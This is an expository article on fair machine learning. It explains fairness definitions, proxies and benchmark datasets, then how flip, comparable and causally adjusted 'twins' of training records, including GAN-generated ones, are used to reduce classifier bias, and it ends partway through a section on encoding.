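# Counterfactual twins of training records as data augmentation for fair classifiers

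## Unfair predictions and why dropping the protected column is not enough

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts new cases into categories, using a rule derived from past cases whose categories are already recorded. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, employers use them to screen applications, and many American courts use them to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again.

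The bank's training data is a table with one row, or record, for each past applicant. A record holds the applicant's features (income, debts, years in the job, postcode, sex, age) and a label, here whether a loan officer approved the loan. Sex and age are protected attributes, meaning features that should not decide the outcome; many papers call them sensitive attributes. After training, the model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance of approval, and the bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.6. Suppose a man and a woman apply with the same income, the same debts and nearly the same work history. He scores 0.66, she scores 0.57, and only he gets the loan. Nobody at the bank wrote a rule that favours men, but if loan officers used to turn women down more readily, the labels reflect that bias, and a model that fits the labels well will reproduce it.

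One remedy is to train the classifier on the original records plus a generated twin of each one. The twin represents the same person with a different protected attribute. Whether this makes the predictions fair depends on what "fair" means, and the main definitions differ.

### Group, individual and counterfactual fairness

Group fairness compares statistics across groups. Its most widely used form, according to the review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, is demographic parity, also known as statistical parity:

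$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, with 1 for the favourable outcome, and $A$ is the protected attribute. The bank satisfies parity if it approves the same share of women as of men. Other fairness criteria also use the true outcome. Equal opportunity, for example, compares approval rates only among people who truly belong to the positive class, and equalized odds also compares them among people in the negative class.

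These quantities are easy to compute from a list of predictions, which goes some way to explain their popularity. They protect nobody in particular, though. A firm can interview the required share of minority candidates while taking little care to pick the strong ones, then point to the poor results as grounds for not hiring from that group. The interview rates match throughout. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used cases of this kind to argue that parity alone is an inadequate notion of fairness, and proposed individual fairness instead: people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. Their formal version is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how far a function may stretch distances. For every two individuals $x$ and $x'$,

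$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$$

Here $M$ is the classifier. Dwork and colleagues let it be random, so $M(x)$ is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 66 percent chance of approval and a 34 percent chance of refusal. The function $d$ measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision, and $D$ measures how different their two distributions are. One choice for $D$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If the bank's two applicants are at distance 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. If we read their scores as chances, they differ by nine points, so the condition fails.

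A classifier that gives everyone the same odds always satisfies the condition, so the condition is only useful together with a goal. Dwork and colleagues minimise the lender's expected loss subject to the constraint, and show that this is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. They imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation setting the metric $d$ in public, and concede that justifying the availability of such a metric is among the most challenging aspects of their framework. Later researchers have mostly replaced $d$ with something cruder. Li, Xia and Liu (2023), in *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, for instance, call two people comparable if their labels agree and their unprotected features differ by no more than set thresholds.

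Dwork and colleagues prove that every classifier obeying the Lipschitz condition (with total variation as $D$) is close to parity exactly when the Earthmover distance between the groups is small, meaning that little total movement, measured by $d$, turns one group's distribution into the other's. Otherwise, individual fairness and parity can conflict. In their example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nine in ten of its members have low credit scores. An equal number of majority members have low scores, but they are a small part of the majority. If a lender shows its better offer only to people with high scores, it treats similar people similarly, but most of the minority sees the worse offer. To restore parity, the lender would have to treat low-scoring minority members like high-scoring majority members. The Lipschitz condition would then require it to treat low-scoring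 majority members similarly too, leaving little choice but to show everyone the same offer.

Counterfactual fairness, due to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compares a person with the same person in a world where the protected attribute had been different. It needs a structural causal model: a set of equations that say how each feature arises from its causes and from unobserved background factors $U$. Given a person with features $X=x$ and protected attribute $A=a$, a prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$,

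$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction this person would receive with the protected attribute set to $a'$, and $\hat{Y}_{a}$ is the prediction with the attribute at its actual value. To calculate $\hat{Y}_{a'}$, we first infer the person's probable background factors from the record. We then set the protected attribute to $a'$, rerun the equations to update every feature the attribute influences, and apply the classifier to the result. The distribution of predictions must be the same as with the attribute at its actual value.

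A toy equation from Kusner and colleagues, $X = A + U$, shows how counterfactual fairness differs from individual fairness. Let $X$ be a test score, $A$ be 0 or 1, and $U$ be ability. Two people both score 5, one with $A=0$ and ability 5, the other with $A=1$ and ability 4. Individual fairness with a metric based only on $X$ would require treating them the same. But with $A=1$, the first person would have scored 6. A classifier that predicts from ability is counterfactually fair, and it treats the two people differently. Some authors use a simpler notion, also described by Benítez-Peña and colleagues, in which only the protected attribute changes and every other feature stays the same. This matches the definition of Kusner and colleagues only if the protected attribute influences none of the other features the classifier uses.

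Papers disagree about how counterfactual fairness relates to group fairness. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) notes that counterfactual fairness does not necessarily bring group fairness, while *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that it is basically equivalent to demographic parity. The answer seems to depend largely on the causal model. If the classifier uses only background factors, and the model assumes that these are independent of the protected attribute, then prediction rates are equal across groups, but they may differ without that assumption. The causal model is also the definition's weak point, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

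### Proxies

Deleting the protected column, an approach Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, fails because of proxies. These are unprotected features that carry information about a protected one. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of the American zip code, which can stand in for race. Lenders exploited the same link long before machine learning through redlining, which meant refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents were poor or not white.

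A proxy can be spread across several columns and go unnoticed. Dwork and colleagues cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends on Facebook. Deleting the field from his own profile would have done little to hide this information.

Deleting the column can even create unfairness where there was none. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car alone overcharges that group, even though it never uses race. If the relationships are linear, putting race back into the regression lets the model subtract the part of the preference for red that comes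 from race. The prediction then depends only on aggression and is counterfactually fair.

The same thing happens in real data, to very different degrees. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of American law students with and without race and sex among the inputs. Without them, the predictions shifted less when the researchers changed a student's race in their causal model, but they still shifted, because admission test scores and earlier grades remained in the data. (This test assumes that their causal model is true.) Li and colleagues avoided causal assumptions and compared real people. On a law school dataset, deleting race reduced the average difference in score between comparable people who passed the bar exam by 44 percent for a logistic regression and 63 percent for a neural network. On the census dataset Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, deletion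 reduced the difference among high earners by only 2.9 and 0.9 percent, respectively. A likely reason is that Adult's "relationship" column also indicates whether someone is married. Le Quy and colleagues could recode it as simply "married" or "other". Part of the remaining difference may not be unfair, since comparable people in this test may also differ slightly in their other features.

Le Quy and colleagues warn that deleting the proxies too, by removing every correlated feature, might make the data far less useful. In the law school case, for example, Kusner and colleagues could not safely use any observed feature because they believed that race and sex influenced both the test scores and the grades.

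### Training on twins

Augmentation with twins leaves the features in place and adds examples. A generator produces one or more candidate twins of each record, with a different value of the protected attribute. A filter removes candidates that are implausible or too far from the original. Each remaining twin needs a label, usually copied from the original. The classifier then trains on the enlarged table, which contains pairs of near-identical people who differ in marital status or race but share an outcome. A rule that relies on the protected attribute or its proxies therefore fits the data less well. This discourages such rules but does not exclude them. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, note that training on real and counterfactual samples together does not guarantee exact counterfactual fairness.

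Researchers usually sort fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by reweighting records. In-processing changes the training procedure, often by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs, for instance with a separate cut-off for each group. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a count of bias mitigation papers in which 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing. Adding twins to the training data is pre-processing, and its practical advantage is that any learning algorithm can use the result without modification. Li and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf logistic regression on their augmented data. They also tried the same twins in an in-processing method that selects, at each training step, the twin on which the model does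 worst.

### The datasets

Five public datasets appear often in this research. The sizes below, from Le Quy and colleagues, are the numbers of records left after they removed incomplete or unusable ones.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Records (after cleaning) | Usual protected attributes | Protected attribute in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above 50,000 dollars a year | 48,842 (45,222) | Sex, race, age | Marital status |
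| COMPAS | Re-arrest within two years | 7,214 (6,172) | Race, sex | Race and sex |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 20,798 (20,798) | Race, sex | Race |
| OULAD | Passing or failing a course | 32,593 (21,562) | Gender | Age band |
| Dutch census | High-level or low-level occupation | 60,420 (60,420) | Sex | Sex |

The last column matters for interpreting the results because Li and colleagues chose attributes for which ordinary training produced significant individual unfairness. Their improvements therefore come from cases where there was unfairness to reduce. By contrast, Le Quy and colleagues found that gender, the usual choice for OULAD, had little effect on the outcome.

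Adult comes from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, as *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) explains. Two thirds of the people in it are men, and about a quarter of the people earn more than the threshold. Law School is based on a 1991 survey of 163 American law schools. *Reranking individuals* (2024) puts the share of students who pass the bar at 89 percent, so accuracy is a poor measure there because a model that predicts a pass for everyone is right about nine times in ten. The name Law School also refers to a second task, predicting first-year grades, for which Kusner and colleagues used the same survey. OULAD, the Open University Learning Analytics dataset, describes students on seven courses at a British distance-learning university in 2013 and 2014. The Dutch census data is from 2001 and has the widest gap between the sexes, with 62.6 percent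 of men and 32.7 percent of women in high-level occupations.

The COMPAS dataset needs more caution. It is named after a commercial tool, Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and criminal histories for defendants in Broward County, Florida. It reported that the tool overstated risk more often for Black defendants than for white defendants (45 percent against 23 percent, as repeated in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, 2025). ProPublica published the data, which became one of the two most popular datasets in the field. Some papers use it to predict re-arrest, and others use it to predict the tool's own risk score.

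*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains why the COMPAS data make a poor benchmark. The label records re-arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. It exists only for people who were free to be arrested again, and the follow-up period differs between those who were re-arrested and those who were not. The race categories are also unreliable. Criminal history is the most awkward problem for anyone building twins. The paper quotes a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests suggested real trouble in a white man but only that a Black man had been living in the city. A twin that changes race and keeps the number of arrests may therefore describe a rather different person.

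The COMPAS data also contain a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had wrongly kept a disproportionate share of reoffenders in its files. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays the advice not to demonstrate new methods on COMPAS at all. Researchers, including Li and colleagues, still do so, with a note that the dataset may not be ideal. Their COMPAS results are evidence of how a method behaves on this kind of table, but very weak evidence of what it would do in a court.

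## What counts as a twin of a record

A twin of a record has a different protected attribute, and whoever builds it must decide what happens to the other features. The simplest choice is to leave them unchanged, which gives a flip twin. A comparable twin may also differ slightly in its other features, as long as it still describes a plausible person. An adjusted twin has the features the original person would have had if their protected attribute had been different. The choice affects how believable the twin is and largely determines what a classifier can learn from it.

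### One husband, three twins

Adult has eight categorical features, such as occupation, and six numerical ones, such as age, according to *Data Augmentation via Diffusion Model to Enhance AI Fairness* (2024). Consider an invented record of a common kind: a 44-year-old man with a bachelor's degree who works 45 hours a week as a manager and earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. His marital status is "married". A separate column, "relationship", gives his role in the household, and for him it contains "husband". If marital status is the protected attribute, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, his twins could look like this:

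| Column | Record | Flip twin | Comparable twin | Adjusted twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Married | Never married | Never married | Never married |
| Relationship | Husband | Husband | Not in family | Not in family |
| Age | 44 | 44 | 45 | 44 |
| Hours per week | 45 | 45 | 43 | 41 |
| Occupation | Manager | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Education | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | Bachelor's |

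The flip twin is an unmarried husband, which is contradictory, not just rare. If sex were the protected attribute, the twin would be a female husband. Li and colleagues note that an algorithm that can freely change age may similarly produce a five-year-old with a doctorate. A classifier trained on such records has to fit cases that will never occur, and Li and colleagues argue that this worsens the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

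Their own definition allows small differences elsewhere. Two records are comparable if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N_d} \mathbb{1}[d_i \neq d_i'] \le T_d, \qquad \max_i |c_i - c_i'| \le T_c, \qquad y = y'$$

The $d_i$ are the $N_d$ discrete features, and the sum counts how many differ. The $c_i$ are the continuous features, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $y$ is the label. A twin differs from the record in at most $T_d$ discrete features and by at most $T_c$ in each continuous feature, and it has the same label. The protected attribute is in neither list of features, so it may differ freely.

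For Adult, Li and colleagues set $T_d = 1$ and $T_c = 0.025$. Ages in the dataset span 73 years, from 17 to 90, so a threshold of 0.025 is about 1.8 years. Adult records age in whole years, so a twin may be at most one year older or younger. Weekly hours run from 1 to 99, so the threshold is 2.45 hours, or two whole hours. Only one of the seven remaining discrete features may differ. A husband's twin must differ in the relationship column, so it must match him in occupation, education, type of employer, race, sex and native country. A flip twin is the limiting case in which both thresholds are zero, but a husband's flip twin would be unmarried and still recorded as a husband. $T_d = 1$ is therefore the smallest value that gives a husband an unmarried twin who could exist.

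Li and colleagues chose these thresholds mainly to obtain enough real comparable pairs for training and testing, rather than to judge which differences matter. On Law School they raised $T_c$ to 0.1 because 0.025 left too few pairs. The number of pairs varies widely. The 30,162 training records of Adult yielded 38,826 comparable pairs among people below the income threshold and only 739 among high earners, probably because few unmarried people in the data earn that much. The Dutch census yielded more than 2.7 million pairs. A shortage of real pairs is one reason to generate twins, which Li and colleagues do with an adversarial network.

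The definition can cause trouble because comparability is not transitive. A man of 44 can be comparable to a man of 45, and the man of 45 to a man of 46, even though the men of 44 and 46 are too far apart in age to be comparable. If a classifier gave every comparable pair exactly the same score, it would have to give the same score to everyone along such a chain, even when the people at its two ends have little in common. The Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues avoids this by allowing small differences in score, which can add up along the chain. Li and colleagues avoid it in practice by trying to shrink the differences without requiring them to be zero.

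The other is the matching label. Suppose two past applicants had the same finances, but the bank gave a loan to only one of them. Their labels differ, so they are not comparable under the definition. If the loan officer was biased, the definition excludes the pair that shows the bias most clearly.

The adjusted twin depends on a structural causal model. The table assumes a model in which marriage adds four hours to this man's working week and does not affect his education or occupation. Without the marriage, he would work 41 hours and still be 44, since marriage does not affect age. A comparable twin's age, by contrast, may differ from his by a year without any causal reason. The adjusted twin's hours differ from his by four, which puts it outside the thresholds of Li and colleagues. Under a model in which marriage also changes careers, the adjusted twin could have a different job.

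### Flip twins as training data

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Discrimination Prevention and Bias Disambiguation*, seem to have been among the first to add flip twins to tabular training data. They copy every record and flip only the protected attribute, so the other features and the label stay the same. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) calls the result an "ideal world" dataset. Both groups are the same size, and the label no longer depends on the protected attribute because each person appears once in each group with the same outcome.

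Sharma and colleagues rank the twins by realism and add the most realistic ones first. *FairGen* (Chaudhary, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) describes the ranking step by step. The method first runs k-means on the real data, which groups records into clusters around average points called centres, to get centres for every combination of protected attribute and label. It then measures how far each twin is from the centres that match its new attribute and copied label. For instance, it compares the husband's flip twin with the centres for real unmarried high earners. A twin's realism score is the inverse of its distance to the farthest of these centres, and the user adds the top $k$ percent of twins to the real data.

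The ranking can put the worst twins last, but it does not repair them. When marital status is protected, every husband's flip twin contains the same contradiction, and the twin may still rank well if the husband's other features resemble those of unmarried high earners. Using the farthest centre is also slightly odd, since a twin in the middle of one real cluster can score badly because another cluster is far away.

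Chaudhary and colleagues tested this kind of augmentation and were unimpressed. They trained three synthetic data generators on either raw or augmented records, trained a classifier on the synthetic output, and tested it on real people from Adult and a German credit dataset. They compared groups by the ratio of their approval rates and by a similar ratio based on equalized odds, where 1 means equality. Across 18 comparisons, augmentation lowered the ratio in 11, raised it in 5 and left it unchanged in 2. The largest fall was in the equalized odds ratio for race on Adult, from 0.93 to 0.58. The test is only weak evidence against flip twins themselves, because these ratios measure group fairness and the generator between the twins and the classifier may have distorted the result.

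*Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority* (2020) also starts from an "ideal" dataset in which every record has a version with the opposite protected attribute and the original label. "Ideal" refers to an experiment in which someone goes back in time and changes only that attribute. The paper's method also uses a network to generate the other features, which suggests that flipping the attribute alone did not seem adequate there either.

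### Full flipping is the same as deleting the column

For a linear model, it is possible to prove what a full set of flip twins teaches. Let the model give each record the score

$$s = w \cdot x + v a + b$$

where $x$ holds the unprotected features and $a$ is the protected attribute, coded $+1$ for married and $-1$ for unmarried. Training chooses the weights $w$, the weight $v$ and the constant $b$ to minimise a loss $\ell(s, y)$, which measures how badly the score fits the label. Assume the loss is convex in the score, meaning that the loss at the midpoint of two scores is never higher than the average of the losses at the two. The logistic loss, the usual choice, has this property.

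Now add the flip twin of every record, with its label copied. The total loss becomes

$$L(w,v,b) = \sum_i \big[\, \ell(w \cdot x_i + b + v a_i,\; y_i) + \ell(w \cdot x_i + b - v a_i,\; y_i) \,\big]$$

Changing the sign of $v$ swaps the two terms in each bracket and leaves their sum alone, so $L(w,v,b) = L(w,-v,b)$. The midpoint of $v$ and $-v$ is zero. Convexity then gives

$$L(w,0,b) \le \tfrac{1}{2} L(w,v,b) + \tfrac{1}{2} L(w,-v,b) = L(w,v,b)$$

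A weight of zero on the protected column is at least as good as any nonzero weight, whatever the weights on the other columns are. With the logistic loss, it is strictly better.

Suppose a record has a positive label, and its features other than marital status give it a score of 0.4. With $v = 0.5$, the record and its twin score 0.9 and $-0.1$, and their logistic losses are 0.341 and 0.744, or about 1.086 together. With $v = 0$, both score 0.4 and the total falls to 1.026. Using marital status therefore reduces the loss on the record by less than it increases the loss on the twin.

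Once $v$ is zero, the loss on the enlarged table is exactly twice the loss on the original records without the protected column. The same $w$ and $b$ minimise both. Full flipping is therefore equivalent to deleting the column, at twice the cost in data. (If training also penalises large weights, doubling the data can make the penalty relatively weaker, which is a side effect and has nothing to do with fairness.)

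The argument extends to many other models. If a model uses the protected attribute, averaging the two scores it would give a person under the two values produces a model that ignores the attribute and, by convexity, fits the enlarged table at least as well. Splitting a decision tree on the column doesn't improve the fit either, because in any group defined by other features the two halves contain the same labels. Neural networks may retain some dependence on the attribute, since their training may not reach the best solution. If the user adds only some of the twins, as the ranking of Sharma and colleagues allows, the table is no longer symmetric and the column will generally keep some weight.

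Flipping the protected attribute leaves its proxies unchanged. Every flip twin of a husband is still a husband, so nothing in the enlarged table penalises the model for using the relationship column. The model may even give that column more weight, because it now has to carry information that it used to share with marital status. *FairGAN* (2018) similarly points out that if a generator of synthetic data randomises the protected column and keeps everything else close to the real data, the real attribute can still be predicted from the other features. Full flipping would not help the car insurer in the example of Kusner and colleagues either, because it would remove the correction for race that the insurer's regression needs.

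The equivalence also affects how to interpret a common fairness test, in which the tester flips the protected column and checks whether the prediction changes. Li and colleagues note that a model can pass perfectly by discarding the column. On Adult, discarding marital status hardly narrowed the difference between real comparable people, so a perfect result on this test would have been very weak evidence of fairness.

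*Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) describes augmentation that gives each person a partner with a different protected status and the same outcome. It suggests that classifiers trained this way are more likely to satisfy counterfactual fairness because the data contain each example's counterfactual. But a flip twin is often not a counterfactual, because a change in protected status can change other attributes too. If the man in the example were unmarried, he would not be a husband.

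Training on comparable twins can do more to reduce a classifier's reliance on proxies. The husband and his comparable twin differ in marital status and relationship but share a label, so any gap between their scores makes the fit worse, whichever of the two columns causes it. Training can reduce the gap by shrinking the weights on both columns, although a linear model could also close it by letting one weight offset the other.

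### Equal or adjusted: two kinds of comparator

Discrimination law has long faced the same choice. A tribunal judges a complaint by comparing the complainant with a "comparator", a real or hypothetical person outside the protected group. In Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, an American employment case quoted in a Phenomenal World essay (2019), the test was whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had been the same". The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, cites the court's wording to support a causal account of discrimination.

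Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, call this the *ceteris paribus* comparator, from the Latin for "all else equal". Formally, it is a profile $(x', a')$ with

$$d(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad a \neq a'$$

where $d$ measures distance on the unprotected features alone and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. A flip twin satisfies this with a distance of zero. A comparable twin satisfies it with a small one. The alternative is the *mutatis mutandis* comparator, meaning "with the appropriate adjustments made". Here a generative model $g$ first converts the complainant's features into what they would have been without the effects of the protected attribute, and the comparator must be close to the result:

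$$d(g(x, a), x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad a \neq a'$$

A record's twin can be a copy with the protected attribute changed and the features it influences adjusted to match. If the protected attribute doesn't influence any other features, this adjusted twin is identical to a copy with only the protected attribute changed.

Their example is a university that grants tenure on the number of publications alone. It rejects Clara, who has 12 papers. It also rejects Mike, who has 12, so her complaint fails if he is the comparator. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers has found that parenthood takes more working time from women than from men. If motherhood reduced her output by six papers, the right comparator may be Vincent, who recently got tenure with 18, and her complaint succeeds. Álvarez and Ruggieri regard any definition of similarity as normative and do not claim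 that Vincent is the correct choice. They think the all-else-equal version is useful for direct discrimination, where the employer uses the protected attribute itself.

An experiment on law school data shows that the choice of twin can greatly change how many people are flagged for possible discrimination. The researchers imagined a school that scores applicants by adding 60 percent of their college grade average to 40 percent of their admission test score, and admits anyone above 20.8. They tested for discrimination against each non-white applicant in two ways. One procedure compared the rejection rate among the 50 most similar non-white applicants with the rate among the 50 most similar white ones, and flagged 61 people, or 1.7 percent. The other used a causal model to adjust the applicant's grades and test score, then looked for white applicants near the adjusted profile. It flagged 337,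 or 9.6 percent. For women, the two counts were much closer, at 229 and 253.

The contrast comes from the causal model's fitted equations, in which being non-white lowers the test score by 4.64 points and the grade average by 0.22. A non-white person's adjusted twin therefore gains about 2.0 points in the school's formula ($0.4 \times 4.64 + 0.6 \times 0.22$), enough to lift many people above the cutoff. For women the gain is less than 0.2 points, because the model gives a woman's male twin a slightly higher test score but lower grades.

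The school's rule uses only grades and test scores, so two applicants with the same grades and scores always get the same decision, and an exact all-else-equal comparison could never flag anyone. The 61 cases arise because the nearest real neighbours are not quite identical. The additional cases depend on the causal model, and on the view that the school should be held responsible for differences that arose before anyone applied. Álvarez and Ruggieri treat all the flagged cases as evidence that would let a complaint proceed, but the school could still try to justify its rule.

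### Whether race or sex can be changed on its own

Both comparators rely on the assumption that we can change someone's race or sex, at least on paper, and still speak of the same person. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, who is Black, puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man.

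Part of the difficulty is that statisticians treat a cause as something that happens to a person at a particular time, such as taking a drug, while everything before that time stays the same. Race is there from birth. Murphy's education, speech and humour all developed while he was living as a Black man in the United States, so there is no earlier, neutral Murphy to assign a race to. Imagining him as white at 23 would mean changing the 23 years before. Researchers usually avoid this problem by studying the decision-maker instead. They send employers matching applications with different names and measure the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in the causal inference literature, which commonly equates the effect with unlawful disparate treatment.

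Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such workarounds solve the practical problem, but her objection is about what race is. She says most academics and judges claim to hold the constructivist view that slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law produced racial categories. On this view, skin colour and names matter because they signal a person's position in the resulting social order. They also affect what the other facts about a person mean, as in the New Orleans defender's remark about arrests.

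If race were only a physical trait, deciding by race would be as arbitrary as deciding by shoe size, and no worse. People think it is worse because of what the category means and what others have done with it. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is a "thick" ethical concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. To show that a decision is discriminatory, we have to explain what the racial category consists of and why acting on it is unfair in the given setting. Measuring a difference between two otherwise identical records is not enough to establish discrimination.

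Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that an adjusted twin, which lets race affect the rest of the record, still has the flaw it was meant to fix. They examine Pearl's treatment of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male and 35 percent of female applicants got in. The gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Pearl draws one arrow from sex directly to admission and another path that runs through choice of department. To separate the two, he has to assume modularity, which means that each mechanism could change while the others, and the meaning of "sex" itself, stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social status. Without them, only a bodily feature remains, and concerns about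 sex discrimination are not about that feature alone.

The married man's record contains a small, clear case of this. For a man, being a husband is what being married consists of, not an effect of marriage, as longer working hours might be. An equation that computes the relationship column from marital status and sex expresses a definition, and nobody could intervene on it. This is harmless for marital status, because a model can update both columns together. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that much of the record is related to race and sex in the same way. If so, a twin that keeps those features describes a person who makes no sense, but if the twin replaces them all, little may remain to identify it as the same person except the unobserved background factors that the causal model introduced.

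A companion essay in Phenomenal World (2019) applies the criticism to a refinement in which the researcher declares some causal paths fair and others unfair, and counts only the unfair ones. Race is still a variable with two values at the top of the causal diagram, and its effects run downwards from there.

### How far the reply succeeds

Álvarez and Ruggieri present the adjusted comparator as their response to Kohler-Hausmann. They agree with her that pairs who differ only in race misrepresent what race does to people's lives, but they conclude that we should improve the comparator rather than give up counterfactuals. Courts need evidence, and a complaint of discrimination already depends on what would have happened to the same person in another group. They also object that she criticises the current model without offering a replacement. Philosophers can argue about similarity case by case,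 but that does not scale to large numbers of people.

The last objection is only partly fair. Kohler-Hausmann does propose replacing the model with an account of the social meanings that make up a category, together with a theory of what is just in the setting at hand. This does not yield a number, so someone who has to process 30,162 records cannot use it directly, but it could guide the choice of which columns to adjust.

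The reply answers half of the objection, the complaint that a flip twin ignores the influence of race on everything else. It leaves the complaint about modularity unanswered, since the law school model contains race as a separate input, with an effect of exactly 4.64 points on the test score. The two sides disagree about whether such an effect exists to be estimated, and more data would not settle that. Álvarez and Ruggieri themselves also raise a practical problem, asking why Clara's comparator should have 18 papers when other profiles could satisfy the definition. Someone has to defend a particular model, and any error in it carries over into the twin.

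Whether a twin describes anyone's alternative life may matter less for training a classifier than in a courtroom. Even a twin that doesn't can discourage a model from relying on marital status or its proxies. The philosophical objection undermines the interpretation that a woman who receives the same score as her twin has received the score she would have had as a man. It does not show that augmentation fails to bring scores closer together.

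Comparable twins are the least exposed, because using them requires only the claim that two people are similar, with no claim about alternative lives. But the method then depends on who counts as similar, and Álvarez and Ruggieri see this as circular: to say that equals deserve equal treatment, we must already have decided who the equals are. Comparable twins would teach a tenure model to treat Clara like Mike, and her six missing papers would still count against her.

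## Generating comparable twins with an adversarial network

Generating a comparable twin does not require a causal model, but the twin has to be a plausible record that stays within the thresholds. Li and colleagues generate such twins, which they call "antidote data", with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks with opposing objectives. The generator produces artificial examples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

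### Why earlier methods trained on impossible people

Several earlier methods for individual fairness also trained on altered records, but they chose the alterations by searching for the classifier's weak spots. Besides the usual training loss, they minimise

$$\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{r \in R(x_i)} \; \ell\big(f(r), y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is the loss, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and label of the $i$-th of $n$ training records. The set $R(x_i)$ contains the permitted altered versions of $x_i$, which differ from it mainly in what they reveal about the protected attribute. The inner maximisation selects the altered version of each record with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier on that version. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. The methods differ mainly in how they define $R(x_i)$. One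 fits a logistic regression that predicts the protected attribute and moves records along the directions that most affect its prediction, while another uses logical rules.

The technique works well for making image classifiers robust because the changes are so small that the altered picture is still realistic. Changing someone's sex or age is not a small change. If age is the protected attribute, the search picks whatever age changes the prediction most, even if the result is a ten-year-old with a doctorate. The changes are also continuous, so they can blend categories that do not blend in reality and could produce a person with half a bachelor's degree and half a doctorate.

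The worry that such records reduce accuracy has some support from fairness testing, a related field in which software searches for pairs of inputs that a model treats differently. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) warns that retraining a model on these pairs can lower its accuracy, or make it collapse, if they lie outside the distribution of the data.

An ordinary GAN would avoid most impossible records because it is trained to imitate real data. But it generates each new record from random noise, so its output isn't a twin of any existing record. Dahal and Kacker (2026) point out in *TabChange* that such models have no mechanism for preserving the identity of a particular record. Li and colleagues address this by giving the generator the original record as an input and having the discriminator judge pairs of records instead of single ones.

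### Turning a record into numbers

Neural networks need numerical inputs, so Li and colleagues use one-hot encoding for categorical columns. Each category gets its own position, with a 1 in the position that applies and a 0 in all the others. If the only categories were "husband", "not in family" and "own child", a husband would be encoded as (1, 0, 0).

For continuous columns they adopt mode-specific normalisation from CTGAN, a GAN that synthesises whole tables. Xu, Skoularidou and colleagues introduced CTGAN in *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019), and *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that researchers still regard it as state of the art. The values in a continuous column often cluster around several typical values, or modes. Xu and colleagues estimated that 57 of the 123 continuous columns in their eight real datasets had more than one mode. When they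 replaced their encoding with simple rescaling of each column to run from −1 to 1, the average performance of classifiers trained on the synthetic tables fell by 25.7 percentage points.

The method describes each column as a mixture of $K$ normal distributions, one for each mode:

$$P(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(c;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Here $c$ is a value in the column, and mode $k$ has weight $w_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The fitting procedure also estimates the number of modes.

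Take the married manager from the earlier example, who works 45 hours a week, and suppose that the fitted mixture for weekly hours has three modes. (The numbers are invented.)

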